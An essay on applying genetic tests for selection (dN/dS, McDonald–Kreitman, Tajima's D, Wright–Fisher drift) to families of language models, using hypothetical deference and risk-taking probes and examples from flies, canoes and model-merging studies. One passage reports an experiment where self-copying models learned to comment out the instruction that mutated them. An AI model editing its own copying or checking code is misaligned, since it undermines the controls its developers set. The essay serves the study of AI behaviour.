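Suppose an outsider puts 100 deference probes and 200 neutral probes to versions two and three of the deferential family, and records each model's most common answer over several tries. Deference rises from 14% to 19%. Seven answers change to backing down and two change the other way, so nine change in total. Among the neutral probes, such as "Name a gemstone", 60 answers change. The ratio is (9/100)/(60/200) = 0.09/0.30 = 0.3. On 100 probes of a second disposition, risk-taking, 30 answers change, so the ratio is 0.30/0.30 = 1.0.

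A geneticist would conclude that selection has kept deference stable and has not acted on risk-taking, even though deference has risen with every release. The ratio counts changes regardless of direction, so seven flips one way and two the other give the same ratio as nine flips towards deference or nine in random directions. A slow but steady rise can easily give a ratio below 1.

Comparing neighbouring versions mostly avoids the problem of repeated change, but comparing version one with version four would not. If every probe had two possible answers and kept flipping at these rates, about 22% of the deference answers and 47% of the neutral ones would differ between versions one and four, giving an uncorrected ratio of 0.48 instead of 0.3.

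Both results depend on an assumption of equal opportunity, that training would change the two kinds of answer equally often if nobody chose among the candidates. Suppose training changes a typical disposition answer in a fraction u of candidates and a typical neutral answer in a fraction v, and the company is w times as likely to pick a candidate with a changed disposition answer as one without. When changes are fairly rare,

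functional-to-neutral ratio ≈ (u/v) × w.

Only w measures selection. If u equals v, the company was less than a third as likely to pick candidates whose deference had changed. But if training changes deference answers in 9% of candidates and gemstone answers in 30%, the ratio is 0.3 even when the company picks at random. The risk-taking result also depends on how often training changes the answers. If gemstone answers change in 30% of candidates and risk-taking answers in 15%, a ratio of 1.0 would mean that the company favoured candidates whose risk-taking answers had changed. If risk-taking answers change in 60%, the same ratio would mean that the company avoided those candidates.

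There is little reason to expect all probes to have equal opportunities to change. A model that firmly believes Paris is the capital of France may give that answer in every version, while diamond and ruby could be so nearly tied as its favourite gemstone that a tiny change in the weights switches the answer. Geneticists can calculate the number of opportunities in DNA from the genetic code. Testers have no such code for probes and would have to measure the opportunities, for example by checking how much siblings vary, as the McDonald–Kreitman test does.

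Directed change can also raise or lower the ratio. If the company trains version three specifically to defer less, perhaps 60 of the 100 deference answers will change, for a ratio of 2.0, even if the company trains only one candidate and so has nothing to select from.

Choosing among candidates can also achieve only so much. Suppose training changes 30 of the 100 deference answers in an average candidate, and each answer changes independently. The number of changes would typically vary by only four or five between candidates, so the least changed of ten would still have about 23. The company could hardly get from 30 to 9 by picking one of them. The limit is much weaker for bacteria, because selection acts on enormous populations over many generations. If deference answers tend to change together, the candidates will differ more from one another and a low count will be easier to find. But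 for a single step between two releases, a ratio of 0.3 more likely means that training seldom affects those answers in the first place.

Sampling error matters less, at least if the probes are independent. The 95% range is then about 0.16 to 0.58 for the deference ratio and about 0.69 to 1.44 for risk-taking. But if the 100 deference probes are really ten questions, each worded ten ways, those ranges are much too narrow.

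### Averages can hide selection

Most of a protein usually cannot change without working less well, so averaging over the whole gene tends to hide a few sites under positive selection. If 290 codons have a ratio of 0.1 and ten have a ratio of 5, the average is about 0.26, which looks like purifying selection. *Viruses are a dominant driver of protein adaptation in mammals* states that a whole-gene ratio exceeds 1 on one branch of a family tree only after an extreme amount of adaptation, so tests that require a ratio above 1 miss most moderate bursts. Testing individual codons across the whole tree helps, but it can miss codons that adapted on only one branch.

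In certain immune genes in humans and mice, nonsynonymous changes accumulate faster than synonymous ones in the part coding for the region that recognises fragments of invaders, while the reverse is true in the rest of the gene.

The same could happen with the risk-taking probes. Suppose ten of them ask about investing savings, and all ten answers change, along with 20 of the other 90. The ratio is 3.3 for the investment questions and 0.74 for the rest, but the overall ratio is still 1.0. Perhaps users liked bold financial advice and didn't care about other risks.

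Testers should choose such groups before they see the results, because chance alone will often make at least one group look unusual. If 100 probes fall into ten groups of ten, and each answer has a 30% chance of changing, at least one group will have six or more changes about 38% of the time.

### Siblings give different ratios from separate lineages

The formula for dN/dS assumes that the differences it counts are fixed, meaning that all members of one lineage have one version and all members of the other have another. Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin found that geneticists often apply the ratio within a single population, where it behaves very differently. Strong positive selection spreads a beneficial change so quickly that two members of the population usually both have it, while neutral differences last longer. Strong positive selection can therefore push the ratio below 1.

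Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin checked this with simulations in which they set the strength of selection. In one pair of runs with Ns = 2, the estimated ratio was 4.1 between two separate populations but 0.5 within a single one, with a 95% range from 0.025 to 5.6. Purifying selection also looks weaker within a population. With Ns = −10, the expected ratio is close to zero between lineages and about 0.1 within one.

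*Multi-Parameter Genomic Evolution of SARS-CoV-2 Across Ten US States* (2026) takes this warning into account. The ratio it discusses rose from about 0.48 to 0.99 and then fell to 0.90 over three phases. Because all the sequences came from one viral population, the study uses the ratio to compare phases and states, and does not give a value above 1 its usual meaning.

Comparing fifty current fine-tunes of one open model would raise the same problem, because the fine-tunes are siblings. The ratio would be equally low whether users had abandoned all the deferential models or all the others, since in both cases the remaining models would agree on deference but still disagree about gemstones. Calculating the kind of ratio that geneticists interpret with the formula requires models from lineages that separated some time ago.

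### Canoes in Polynesia

Cultural traits are also inherited without genes. Rogers and Ehrlich, in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change* (2008), made a similar comparison for canoes from ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji. Using a survey of Oceanic canoes that Haddon and Hornell published in the 1930s, they recorded the presence or absence of 96 functional traits, such as how builders attached the outrigger, and 38 symbolic ones, such as carved figureheads and shell inlay. Unlike bad lashings, which can drown a crew, a figurehead presumably doesn't affect survival.

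Rogers and Ehrlich measured the distance between each pair of island groups by dividing the number of traits that only one group had by the number that at least one of them had. This is similar to dividing by opportunities, because it adjusts for the larger number of functional traits and ignores traits that neither group had. A greater distance indicated faster change, because the societies descended from a common culture that began spreading through the region 2,500 to 3,000 years ago.

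Functional traits had changed more slowly than symbolic ones. A simple sign test of which distance was larger for each pair of island groups gave a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ for a difference this consistent. However, each island group appears in ten pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Rogers and Ehrlich therefore randomly relabelled traits as functional or symbolic 10,000 times and got a result at least as extreme 56 times, or 0.56%. This is much weaker evidence than the sign test result, though still fairly strong. They interpreted the slower change in functional traits as purifying selection. In some simulations, around half the people on long voyages died, so people had good reason to keep designs that worked.

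The archaeologist Stephen Shennan welcomed the study in *Canoes and cultural evolution* (2008) but saw two ways to explain its main result. Bad designs may have disappeared because their crews drowned, or because builders watched canoes perform and copied the better ones. Both explanations fit the slow rate of change, but copying could work much faster, so knowing how quickly designs changed might help to separate the two.

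Using symbolic traits as the neutral baseline is more of a problem. Rogers and Ehrlich suggested that people may have used canoe decorations to set their group apart from others, which would make the decorations change faster than they would by chance. The later paper *Inferring population histories using cultural data* (Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich, 2009) describes symbolic traits as "probably subject to cultural selection for rapid divergence". If so, the ratio would fall below 1 even if functional traits had drifted freely. The evidence shows that the two kinds of trait changed at different rates, but not which of them departed from neutrality.

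The level of detail in the list of traits could also bias the comparison. If Haddon and Hornell described individual decorations closely but grouped hulls into broad types, decorations would appear to change faster. Relabelling traits at random would not remove that bias, because the difference in detail would remain in the data. Rogers and Ehrlich found that removing 18 traits that largely duplicated others made little difference to the results, but this does not test whether the original survey divided one kind of trait more finely than the other.

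It is also unclear whether the island groups count as separate lineages. Groups with similar functional traits were no more likely to have similar decorations (a correlation of 0.001). Shennan had expected some correlation, because colonists would have brought both kinds of trait with them. He took its absence to mean that selection had overwhelmed the evidence of shared descent. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* reports that neither kind of trait fits a genealogical pattern, and that selection on canoe structure is hard to separate from biases in what people copy. Borrowing between islands, a form of horizontal transfer, could have produced much of this.

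Later research gives the general pattern some support. *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates* (Currie and Mace, 2014) found that the traits that changed fastest in island southeast Asia and the Pacific also tended to change fastest in sub-Saharan Africa. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites this work as evidence that traits tied to the physical environment, such as technology, change more slowly than social ones, possibly because natural selection acts on them directly. But some traits may be harder to change, which would produce the same ranking in both regions without selection.

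### Language models bred under known selection

In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), Arend Hintze knew what selection rewarded because he wrote the rules, whereas nobody can go back and check which canoe traits mattered. Each model's genome was a text that served as both a program and training data. Running it trained a new model to recite the same text, and any mistakes were mutations. At each step, several offspring competed and the best one replaced the parent, even if the parent was better.

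Hintze followed three lineages. One carried an abridged short story and another a set of 100 facts. This content had no function of its own, and selection rewarded accurate, efficient copying. The third lineage carried a controller for a simple game, and selection rewarded only the controller's score.

| Content | What selection rewarded | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Controller (64 letters) | Its score in the game | Score rose from 0.475 to a perfect 1.0 by step 107 |
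| Story (2,141 bytes) | Accurate, cheap copying | Lost its title and many words, and shrank to 1,282 bytes |
| 100 facts | Accurate, cheap copying | After 300 steps, 26 lines had mutated and the model answered 84 questions |
| Replication code in the controller's lineage | Only that copying still worked | One mutation doubled the cost of copying, and another damaged the mutation mechanism |

In the game, the controller had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Its sensors had a blind spot between them, so it had to remember what it had already seen. No controller without memory could score above 0.775, and the evolved one passed that score within eight steps. When Hintze disabled its memory, the score fell to 0.5. This is good evidence of adaptation, because random changes would be very unlikely to produce a working memory.

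The controller's rapid change is not evidence of selection, though, because Hintze deliberately raised its mutation rate by training each model to be uncertain about those 64 letters. Each letter had about a 1 in 16 chance of changing, so a typical offspring differed from its parent in about four of them. The rest of the genome had about 3,400 bytes, and 16 of every 20 offspring copied them exactly, which works out at roughly one mutation per 15,000 bytes. The controller mutated about a thousand times as fast as the rest before any selection. A ratio calculated as if both parts mutated at the same rate would be about a thousand even if the winning offspring had been picked at random.

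The story had a different problem, because deleting text from it lowered the cost of copying. The fitness formula divided the square of copying accuracy by this cost, so selection may well have favoured the two deletions that removed 859 bytes, about 40% of the story's length. Using all changes to the story to measure neutral change would therefore have given an overestimate and made the ratio too low. It would have been better to count only changes that kept the story's length the same, such as swapping one letter for another. In the controller's lineage, where cost did not affect fitness, even deletions would have been closer to neutral.

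The facts show how easily unequal opportunity can look like selection. Hintze recorded both the text of each fact and whether the model could answer the question. Selection rewarded neither, but 26 of the 100 lines changed and only 16 answers were lost. Most of the mutations were in the questions, as when a line about Wimbledon began "Sporo played at", and models could often still answer the original question. Someone who used the text as the neutral marker and the answers as the functional trait would get 0.16/0.26, or about 0.6, and might infer purifying selection on knowledge. (With only 100 facts, part of the gap could be luck.)

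The replication code shows that a feature can be functional without selection protecting it. At step 2 of the controller's lineage, a mutation made training run longer than necessary in two out of three organisms, which doubled the computation needed to make a copy from 11.5 to 23.1 trillion operations. The mutation persisted because only the game score counted. At step 97, the code that created variation in the controller mutated and could no longer write three of its twelve possible letters. Similarly, if a company stopped testing for a disposition before launch, the ratio for that disposition might rise from 0.3 towards 1 because the company had stopped rejecting changed candidates, not because it had begun to prefer them.

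Selection can also act on the mutation rate itself. In another experiment, Hintze used the models' weights as the genome and had each model write the program that copied and mutated them. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, most died out as harmful mutations accumulated, but in twelve populations, models independently began writing two extra characters that turned the mutation instruction into a comment, which the computer ignored. For 20 generations, every child had exactly the same weights as its parent. Selection strongly favored models that copied themselves exactly, because none of their children had fatal mutations, but the functional-to-neutral ratio over those generations would be zero divided by zero.

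## Can a McDonald–Kreitman comparison be run on model families?

The ratio of 0.3 for deference was hard to interpret because nobody knew how often training would change deference answers if the company picked its candidates at random. We can estimate this by comparing sibling models, the candidates trained for the same release. If siblings nearly always agree about deference but often disagree about gemstones, then training seldom changes deference, and selection isn't needed to explain why it changes slowly along the lineage. The McDonald–Kreitman test in genetics uses variation within a species in the same way. It compares the ratio of functional to neutral changes between lineages with the ratio of functional to neutral variation within them.

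### The fruit-fly gene

McDonald and Kreitman (1991) introduced the test in *Adaptive protein evolution at the Adh locus in Drosophila*. They compared the DNA of Adh, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, in three closely related species of fruit fly. They classified each change as synonymous or nonsynonymous, and as either a fixed difference between species or a variation within a species.

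| Changes in Adh | Fixed between species | Variable within a species |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsynonymous | 7 (Dn) | 2 (Pn) |
| Synonymous | 17 (Ds) | 42 (Ps) |

If a fraction λ of nonsynonymous mutations are neutral, only chance determines whether those mutations spread. *Natural Selection III. Genome-wide extent of selection* explains that if the rest are too harmful to spread, the ratio of nonsynonymous to synonymous changes should be the same for fixed differences between species as for variation within them, because λ reduces both nonsynonymous counts by the same factor. The comparison doesn't require knowing λ, the mutation rate or the time since the species separated. Beneficial nonsynonymous mutations raise the ratio among fixed differences, because they spread so quickly that they hardly add to the variation within a species.

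In Adh the ratio is 7/17, or 0.41, among fixed differences and 2/42, or 0.05, among variable sites. An imbalance this large would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.006. Geneticists summarise it with the neutrality index,

NI = (Pn/Ps) / (Dn/Ds),

which is 1 under neutrality and 0.116 here. They also estimate the share of nonsynonymous fixed differences that positive selection produced,

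α = 1 − (Ds·Pn)/(Dn·Ps),

which equals 1 − NI, or 0.88. The reasoning behind α is simple. The variation within species has 2 nonsynonymous changes for every 42 synonymous ones, so 17 synonymous fixed differences should come with about 0.8 nonsynonymous ones. There are 7, which leaves an excess of about 6.2, or 88% of the total. McDonald and Kreitman suggested that the excess came from advantageous mutations.

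The estimate depends heavily on the two variable nonsynonymous sites. If the sample had contained four, α would have been 0.77, and Fisher's exact test would have given a probability of about 0.04 that chance alone would produce a table at least as lopsided with the same row and column totals. Even with the actual counts, the approximate 95% range for α runs from 0.39 to 0.98.

The test can find selection that dN/dS misses. In an example from *Natural Selection III*, 20% of a gene's nonsynonymous mutations are neutral, 1% give a 0.1% advantage, and the population has 10,000 members. The expected dN/dS is 0.4, which would usually suggest purifying selection, but half of it comes from advantageous mutations. Variation within the species would give a ratio of about 0.2, so α would be 1 − 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

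### The same table for probes

For models, disposition probes replace nonsynonymous sites and neutral probes replace synonymous ones. A probe is a fixed difference if all sampled siblings in one lineage give one answer and all those in the other give another. It is variable if siblings within either lineage disagree. The table excludes probes that every model answers the same way. The test uses raw counts, as *Practical Approaches for Detecting Selection in Microbial Genomes* points out, so testers don't have to work out how many opportunities each kind of answer had to change.

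The example of the deferential family should include unreleased updates between versions two and three. If version three came directly from version two, choosing among version two's siblings could not have created a fixed difference, because the company could only have picked an answer that one of those siblings already gave, and that probe would count as variable. So suppose the company made about a dozen such updates, training several candidates each time and continuing from one of them. An answer that arose by accident in one chosen candidate could then have passed to all its descendants.

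Suppose also that the company kept four siblings of each version, and that all the changes counted earlier (9 in deference, 30 in risk-taking and 60 in neutral answers) are fixed differences. Siblings disagree on 5 of the 100 probes for each disposition and on 40 of the 200 neutral probes. The odds ratio in the table is (Dn/Ds)/(Pn/Ps), the reciprocal of the neutrality index.

| Probes | Fixed differences | Variable among siblings | Odds ratio | α |
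|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60 | 40 | | |
| Deference | 9 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| Risk-taking | 30 | 5 | 4.0 | 0.75 |

The deference result is entirely ordinary. With these row and column totals, 9 is the likeliest number of fixed differences. For risk-taking, the probability of so large an imbalance is about 0.006, and α suggests that about 22 of the 30 changes need an explanation other than chance. (Developers who trained the models to take more risks would produce the same excess.)

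The simple ratios were 0.3 for deference and 1.0 for risk-taking. Siblings differ on 5% of disposition probes and 20% of neutral ones, so training changes disposition answers only about a quarter as often. Dividing the simple ratios by 0.25 gives 1.2 for deference and 4.0 for risk-taking. Deference therefore changed at about the rate expected from its variation, while risk-taking changed at four times the expected rate. The simple ratios had suggested nearly the opposite, that selection had held deference back and left risk-taking alone. In the earlier formula, where the ratio is (u/v) × w, 0.25 is the sibling estimate of u/v, and dividing by it leaves w, the company's preference for changed candidates.

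Both estimates are rough. The 95% range for the odds ratio is about 0.4 to 3.8 for deference, so the company could have had a moderate preference for or against it. For risk-taking the range is 1.4 to 11, which puts α anywhere from 0.30 to 0.91. Adding neutral probes would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only five variable probes for each disposition.

### Which models count as siblings?

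The result depends on where the variation comes from. Seed replicates, which differ only in their random numbers, show what training produces before anyone chooses among the models. This is an advantage over biology, where a species' variation has already been through some selection.

However, seed replicates may vary less than the candidates a company chooses from, which can also differ in data mixture, reward signal or length of training. Suppose the real candidates disagreed on 20 risk-taking probes and 40 neutral ones, but seed replicates disagreed on 5 and 40. Random choice among the candidates could then produce the 30 fixed differences, but comparing those differences with the seed replicates would still give an odds ratio of 4. The best sample is therefore every candidate the company considered, including those it rejected. Seed replicates are a good substitute only when the candidates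 differed mainly in their random seeds.

Sibling fine-tunes are much easier to obtain. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyses 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and reconstructs family trees that connect fine-tuned models to the models they came from. Outsiders could probe hundreds of descendants of one open model, and so study far more variation than a company's few candidates would provide. But people fine-tune models for different purposes. One may want a cautious medical assistant and another a bold trading adviser, so their models will disagree about risk for reasons other than chance. If the siblings disagreed on 25 risk-taking probes and 60 neutral ones, the odds ratio in the example would fall from 4 to 1.2, and the test would miss the company's preference.

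The changes in these family trees also have a consistent direction. Descendants tend to have more permissive licences, support only English, and have shorter, more standardised descriptions. The study calls these changes "directional drifts", but directed change or selection would produce a consistent direction across many families, and chance would not. The study takes its traits from metadata and written descriptions, so it doesn't show whether dispositions change in the same way. Comparing fine-tunes with similar purposes and training data could reduce the problem, but the sample would be much smaller.

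Released variants, such as dated snapshots or versions for different products, are the easiest models to test but the most misleading, because the company has already chosen which ones to release. Suppose a preference for bold candidates also influenced that choice, so that the released variants disagree on 20 risk-taking probes instead of 5. With 40 variable neutral probes, the odds ratio would be (30/60)/(20/40), which is exactly 1, because the preference would affect both columns and cancel out. The company's choices can also inflate the odds ratio. If it wants its released variants to behave consistently and holds back any whose attitude to risk stands out, they might disagree on only one risk-taking probe, for an odds ratio of 20.

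| Source of variation | What has happened to it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Every candidate considered | No choice yet | Few, apart from small numbers |
| Seed replicates | No choice yet, but only random numbers differ | Too much apparent selection if real candidates varied more |
| Sibling fine-tunes | Different developers trained them for different purposes | Too little apparent selection |
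| Released variants | The company has already chosen among them | Error in either direction |

The number of siblings also affects the comparison. With only a few, some differences will look fixed when they are not. If 80% of version three's possible siblings would give the same answer to a probe, four siblings will all give that answer 41% of the time. More siblings reduce this error but create another, because nearly every easily changed probe will vary in at least one sibling. Suppose training changes a typical disposition answer in 5% of candidates and a typical neutral answer in 30%. Among ten candidates, about 40% of disposition probes and 97% of neutral ones would show at least one change. Their ratio would be 0.41 instead of the true 0.17, which would hide much of the selection. Averaging the differences between pairs of siblings, instead of counting every probe on which any siblings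 differ, would largely avoid this second error.

### One training change can flip many probes

Standard versions of the test treat each change as a separate event. This assumption doesn't fully hold for DNA, because a change can spread by hitchhiking with a favoured change at a neighbouring site, though recombination, the shuffling of DNA from two parents, gradually breaks these links. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such shuffling. A batch of examples about bold entrepreneurs could change a model's answers about investing, careers and mountain climbing at once, and its descendants would inherit all of those changes.

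Suppose the 100 risk-taking probes measure only 20 separate tendencies, with five probes for each that always change together. The 30 fixed differences then count as 6 independent events, and the 5 variable probes count as 1. If the neutral probes remain independent, the odds ratio is still 4 and α is still 0.75, but the probability of such an imbalance arising by chance rises from 0.006 to about 0.25.

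Larger changes cause a worse problem. Suppose 1 in 20 candidates acquires a general boldness that flips 30 risk-taking answers, and the company ignores it when choosing. Over twelve random choices, the lineage has a 46% chance of picking a bold candidate at least once. There is also a 66% chance that none of eight siblings is bold. Both happen about 30% of the time, and the table would then show 30 fixed differences in risk-taking but hardly any variation among the siblings. A tester would probably report strong selection.

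*Evidence for Pervasive Adaptive Protein Evolution in Wild Mice* dealt with a similar but milder problem. It used two copies of each gene from each of 15 animals, and two copies from one mouse may not be independent. To check whether this biased α, the researchers made 20 further data sets, picking one of the two copies at random for every animal and site. Testers could do the same with probes by using a large set of seed replicates to find groups of probes whose answers change together, then repeatedly drawing one probe from each group and checking whether the odds ratio stays similar.

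That check won't help if a single update caused all the changes. A lineage with twelve updates contains only twelve choices, however many probes the tester has. Testing the stored intermediate models would therefore be worthwhile, because it would show when the answers changed. If the 30 answers changed across seven updates, that would be much better evidence of a lasting preference than if they all changed in one.

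Merging models may help separate linked traits. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) treats merging as the counterpart of recombination and finds that merged language models can outperform all their specialist parents. An experimenter could merge a risk-taking candidate with a cautious sibling in various proportions and look for models that inherit good instruction-following without the risk-taking. If companies preferred those models as much as the risk-taking candidate, risk-taking was probably hitchhiking on instruction-following. The method is limited because, as the paper also finds, lineages that have learned conflicting conventions lose the ability to merge.

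### Harmful variants and moving standards

Slightly harmful mutations are the best-known weakness of the test in biology. They can persist in a species for a while, adding to the variation within it, but they rarely become fixed. This raises Pn without raising Dn, so the estimate of α is too low. Since harmful variants are usually rare within a species, a common remedy is to ignore rare variants. *Two decades of suspect evidence for adaptive molecular evolution* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2021), for example, counted only variants with a frequency above 20%. The asymptotic test, which *asymptoticMK* (Haller and Messer, 2017) made available as a web tool, instead estimates α separately for variants of different frequencies, fits a curve to the estimates, and takes the curve's value for variants that are almost fixed. Single genes have few variants to discard, and *impMKT* proposes a correction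 for them that finds considerably more evidence of positive selection.

These repairs would not work on seed replicates. If training makes 30% of candidates slightly incoherent, 30% of the replicates will be incoherent, because no selection has yet made the fault rare. A tester could put the replicates through the company's launch tests and repeat the analysis with only those that pass. Suppose one of the eight replicates fails, and 3 of the 5 variable risk-taking probes and 4 of the 40 neutral ones vary only because of it. Removing it raises the odds ratio from 4 to 9 and α from 0.75 to 0.89. Both analyses are useful, because the first describes the company's choices among all the candidates and the second describes its choices among those good enough to launch.

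Changes in population size can push α in the other direction. Slightly harmful mutations are more likely to become fixed in a small population, as Ohta's theory predicts. If the population then grows, selection removes such mutations from the current variation, but those already fixed remain and look like adaptations. The wild-mouse study tries to allow for this by estimating past population sizes and calculating how many harmful mutations should have become fixed.

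A company's standards can change in the same way. Suppose it once chose candidates without regard to risk-taking, and the candidates disagreed on 15 risk-taking probes for every 40 neutral ones. By the time 60 neutral differences had become fixed, about 22 risk-taking differences would have too. If the company then introduced a strict test, and the candidates that passed disagreed on only 5 risk-taking probes for every 40 neutral ones, the odds ratio would be about 3 and α about 0.66, even though nobody had ever preferred a bolder model. Using all the candidates, including those that failed the new test, would avoid this error.

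Population size can also mean the size of the text sample a model learns from, as in Gilestro's theory of a learner trained on its parent's output. Smaller samples lose rare behaviours faster. A company that began distilling from a million examples instead of ten thousand should therefore expect less chance variation, even if it continued to train the same number of candidates. The odds ratio would hardly change if the larger sample affected neutral and disposition answers alike, but it could change a lot if risk-taking depended on a few rare examples and gemstone preferences on common ones.

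Chen and colleagues show how serious such changes can be. They applied the McDonald–Kreitman test and PAML, a program that looks for unusually rapid change across a family tree, to the same 5,425 fruit-fly genes. The first method identified 186 genes as adaptive and the second 145, but only nine genes were on both lists, and about five would be expected by chance. Merging 20 to 30 genes at a time gave the tests more data, but the overlap was still no greater than chance (20 of 200 merged genes). In simulations with constant purifying selection, by contrast, PAML also identified 83% of the single genes that the McDonald–Kreitman test identified. The real data did show some agreement at a looser threshold, with 91 shared genes against an expected 54.

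Their explanation is that purifying selection changes over time and between species. The ratio of nonsynonymous to synonymous variation per site is 0.152 in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* and 0.248 in its relative *Arabidopsis lyrata*. The ratio for the differences between the two species is 0.184. Using the variation in *thaliana* gives an α of 0.17, and using that in *lyrata* gives −0.35, so whether the test suggests positive selection depends on which species' variation is used.

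There are signs that constraint changes in AI too, at least for architectures. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* reports that more optimised systems have a larger share of harmful modifications. If this also holds for dispositions, version three's siblings might vary less than version two's, and a tester who used only the later group would overestimate selection. A tester can guard against this by sampling siblings at several points in a lineage and checking whether the result stays the same. For biology, Chen and colleagues recommend mapping changes in purifying selection before looking for adaptation.

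An imperfect neutral marker can also create false positives. *Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?* warns that weak purifying selection on synonymous sites reduces fixed differences more than it reduces variation, which can make α too high. Suppose the company's AI judge slightly prefers common gemstones, and this preference cuts the neutral fixed differences from 60 to 30 but leaves the 40 variable probes unchanged. The odds ratio for deference doubles to 2.4, and α rises from 0.17 to 0.58, even though the judge has no preference about deference.

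### The HKA test and Tajima's D

Two other tests also use variation within a population. Richard Hudson, Martin Kreitman and Montserrat Aguadé published the HKA test in 1987. It compares different regions of DNA. Under neutrality, a region that mutates quickly should have both more variation within a species and more differences between species. For probes, the test would compare the number of fixed differences per variable probe, which is 1.5 for the neutral set, 1.8 for deference and 6 for risk-taking. These ratios use the same counts as before, read across the rows of the table instead of down the columns.

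The HKA test is more useful when no clean neutral marker exists, because a tester can compare many dispositions and look for one that differs from the rest. Its weakness is that separate DNA regions may have different histories. The McDonald–Kreitman test mostly avoids this by comparing neighbouring sites in one gene. Probes have no equivalent of neighbouring sites, so the McDonald–Kreitman test has less of an advantage when applied to models.

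Tajima's D needs only one lineage. It compares two estimates of variation, one based on the average number of differences between pairs and the other on the number of variable sites. With ten siblings and 40 variable probes, neutrality predicts about 14 differences per pair. If only one sibling differs from the rest on each variable probe, the average is 8 and D is negative. If siblings split five against five on every probe, the average is 22 and D is positive. Geneticists often take a negative D as a sign that a beneficial mutation recently swept through the population, and a positive D as a sign that selection is keeping several variants in circulation.

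Growth or decline in a population can produce the same patterns as selection. In *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection*, Kern and Hahn consider the McDonald–Kreitman test much more robust to such histories than Tajima's D. The problem is worse for models, because ten seed replicates all start from the same parent and change separately. If changes are fairly rare, most variable probes will differ in only one replicate, so D will be negative even if the company chooses at random. A tester would have to compare D for disposition probes with D for neutral ones, and might as well then use the full McDonald–Kreitman table.

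### The dispute over adaptation in nature

Biologists still disagree about how common adaptation is in nature, which the test should have settled if it works. In 2018 Kern and Hahn argued that modern genetic data had overwhelmingly rejected the neutral theory. Their main evidence from the test was a series of fruit-fly studies suggesting that positive selection had fixed about 50% of all amino-acid changes. The overall estimate for humans was close to zero, but they pointed to signs of pervasive adaptation in genes that interact with pathogens. *Viruses are a dominant driver of protein adaptation in mammals* estimates α separately for proteins that interact with viruses and for other proteins.

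Kern and Hahn also noted that DNA regions with little recombination tend to have little variation. They attributed this to selection on nearby sites and concluded that almost no part of any genome escapes its effects. They acknowledged that the McDonald–Kreitman test, awkwardly, takes its predictions from the neutral model they reject. They saw little alternative, because if adaptation were the starting assumption, failing to reject it would prove nothing.

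Jensen, Payseur and colleagues (2019), in *The importance of the Neutral Theory in 1968 and 50 years on*, replied that the fruit-fly estimates are uncertain and mostly concern protein-coding DNA, which makes up less than 2% of the human genome. They called it circular to study genes that evolve rapidly, ignore the neutral changes everywhere else, and then reject a major role for neutrality. They also offered another explanation for the lack of variation in regions with little recombination. When selection removes a harmful mutation, it also removes nearby neutral variants, and one analysis found that this fitted human data much better than repeated positive selection did.

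The two sides partly disagree about what the neutral theory claims. de Jong, van Oosterhout and colleagues, in *Moderating the neutralist–selectionist debate*, distinguish it from strict neutrality, the hypothesis that no selection occurs. Evidence of selection therefore refutes the neutral theory only if the selection is positive and common. If the 50% estimate is right, Kern and Hahn seem to have the better case on fruit-fly proteins, since the rest of the genome has no bearing on that question. But Chen and colleagues' results give strong reason to doubt estimates of this kind. Galtier (2024), in *Half a Century of Controversy*, describes the debate as still passionate and now spread across many more topics.

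Jensen and colleagues' complaint about circularity applies to model families, because running the test only on the dispositions that changed most would exaggerate how much selection acts on dispositions in general. α also differs greatly between flies and humans, so one company's α may not hold for another's models.

*Estimating the proportion of beneficial mutations that are not adaptive in mammals* emphasises that a mutation can be beneficial because it repairs earlier damage, without adapting the organism to anything new. Even a correct α can therefore include repairs as well as new adaptations. Similarly, if a model becomes too timid by accident and the company later favours bolder candidates to restore the old behaviour, α will include the repair as selection for boldness.

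Selection can also be strong and leave almost no trace in the fixed differences. Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*, estimates that around 1% of amino-acid changes are beneficial, far more than biologists had thought. But a change that helps in one environment may do harm in another, and if the environment shifts before the change spreads through the population, it may never become fixed. The same could happen to deference if users rewarded it in one release and complained about it in the next. The company would have selected on deference both times, but versions far apart in the lineage might differ no more than they would by chance.

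## How far could a disposition wander by chance alone?

The McDonald–Kreitman test counts changed answers, regardless of the direction of change. An outsider could instead treat deference as a score that rose from 10% to 25%, and ask whether chance alone could plausibly have moved it that far. This requires a model of random change, and geneticists usually start with the Wright–Fisher model, which Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher developed about a century ago.

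In the model, each generation has n members, and each member copies a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. Several can copy the same one. If a share p of the population has some trait, the next generation's share is also p on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(p(1 − p)/n). Each generation starts from the previous one's share, so nothing pulls the share back to its original value and the random changes add up. Eventually every member has the trait or none does, and copying alone can't change that.

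Variety therefore shrinks over time. Geneticists often measure it by H, the probability that two randomly chosen members differ. After t generations its expected value is

H_t = H_0(1 − 1/n)^t.

A population of 100 loses half its variety in about 69 generations, and a population of 10 loses half in about 7.

### Models trained on model output

A model that learns from its parent's answers can drift in the same way. Gilestro's simplest learner is a list of items with probabilities, where an item might be a fact, a skill or a way of behaving. Each child draws n samples from its parent and takes the frequencies in those samples as its own probabilities. This is exactly the Wright–Fisher model, with training examples in place of animals.

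If version two of the deferential family learned how to handle objections from 100 of version one's answers, version one would back down in about 10 of them, but 7 or 13 would not be surprising. The back-down rate would have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points after one generation and about 6 after four. With 10,000 answers per generation, the standard deviation would be 0.6 points after four generations.

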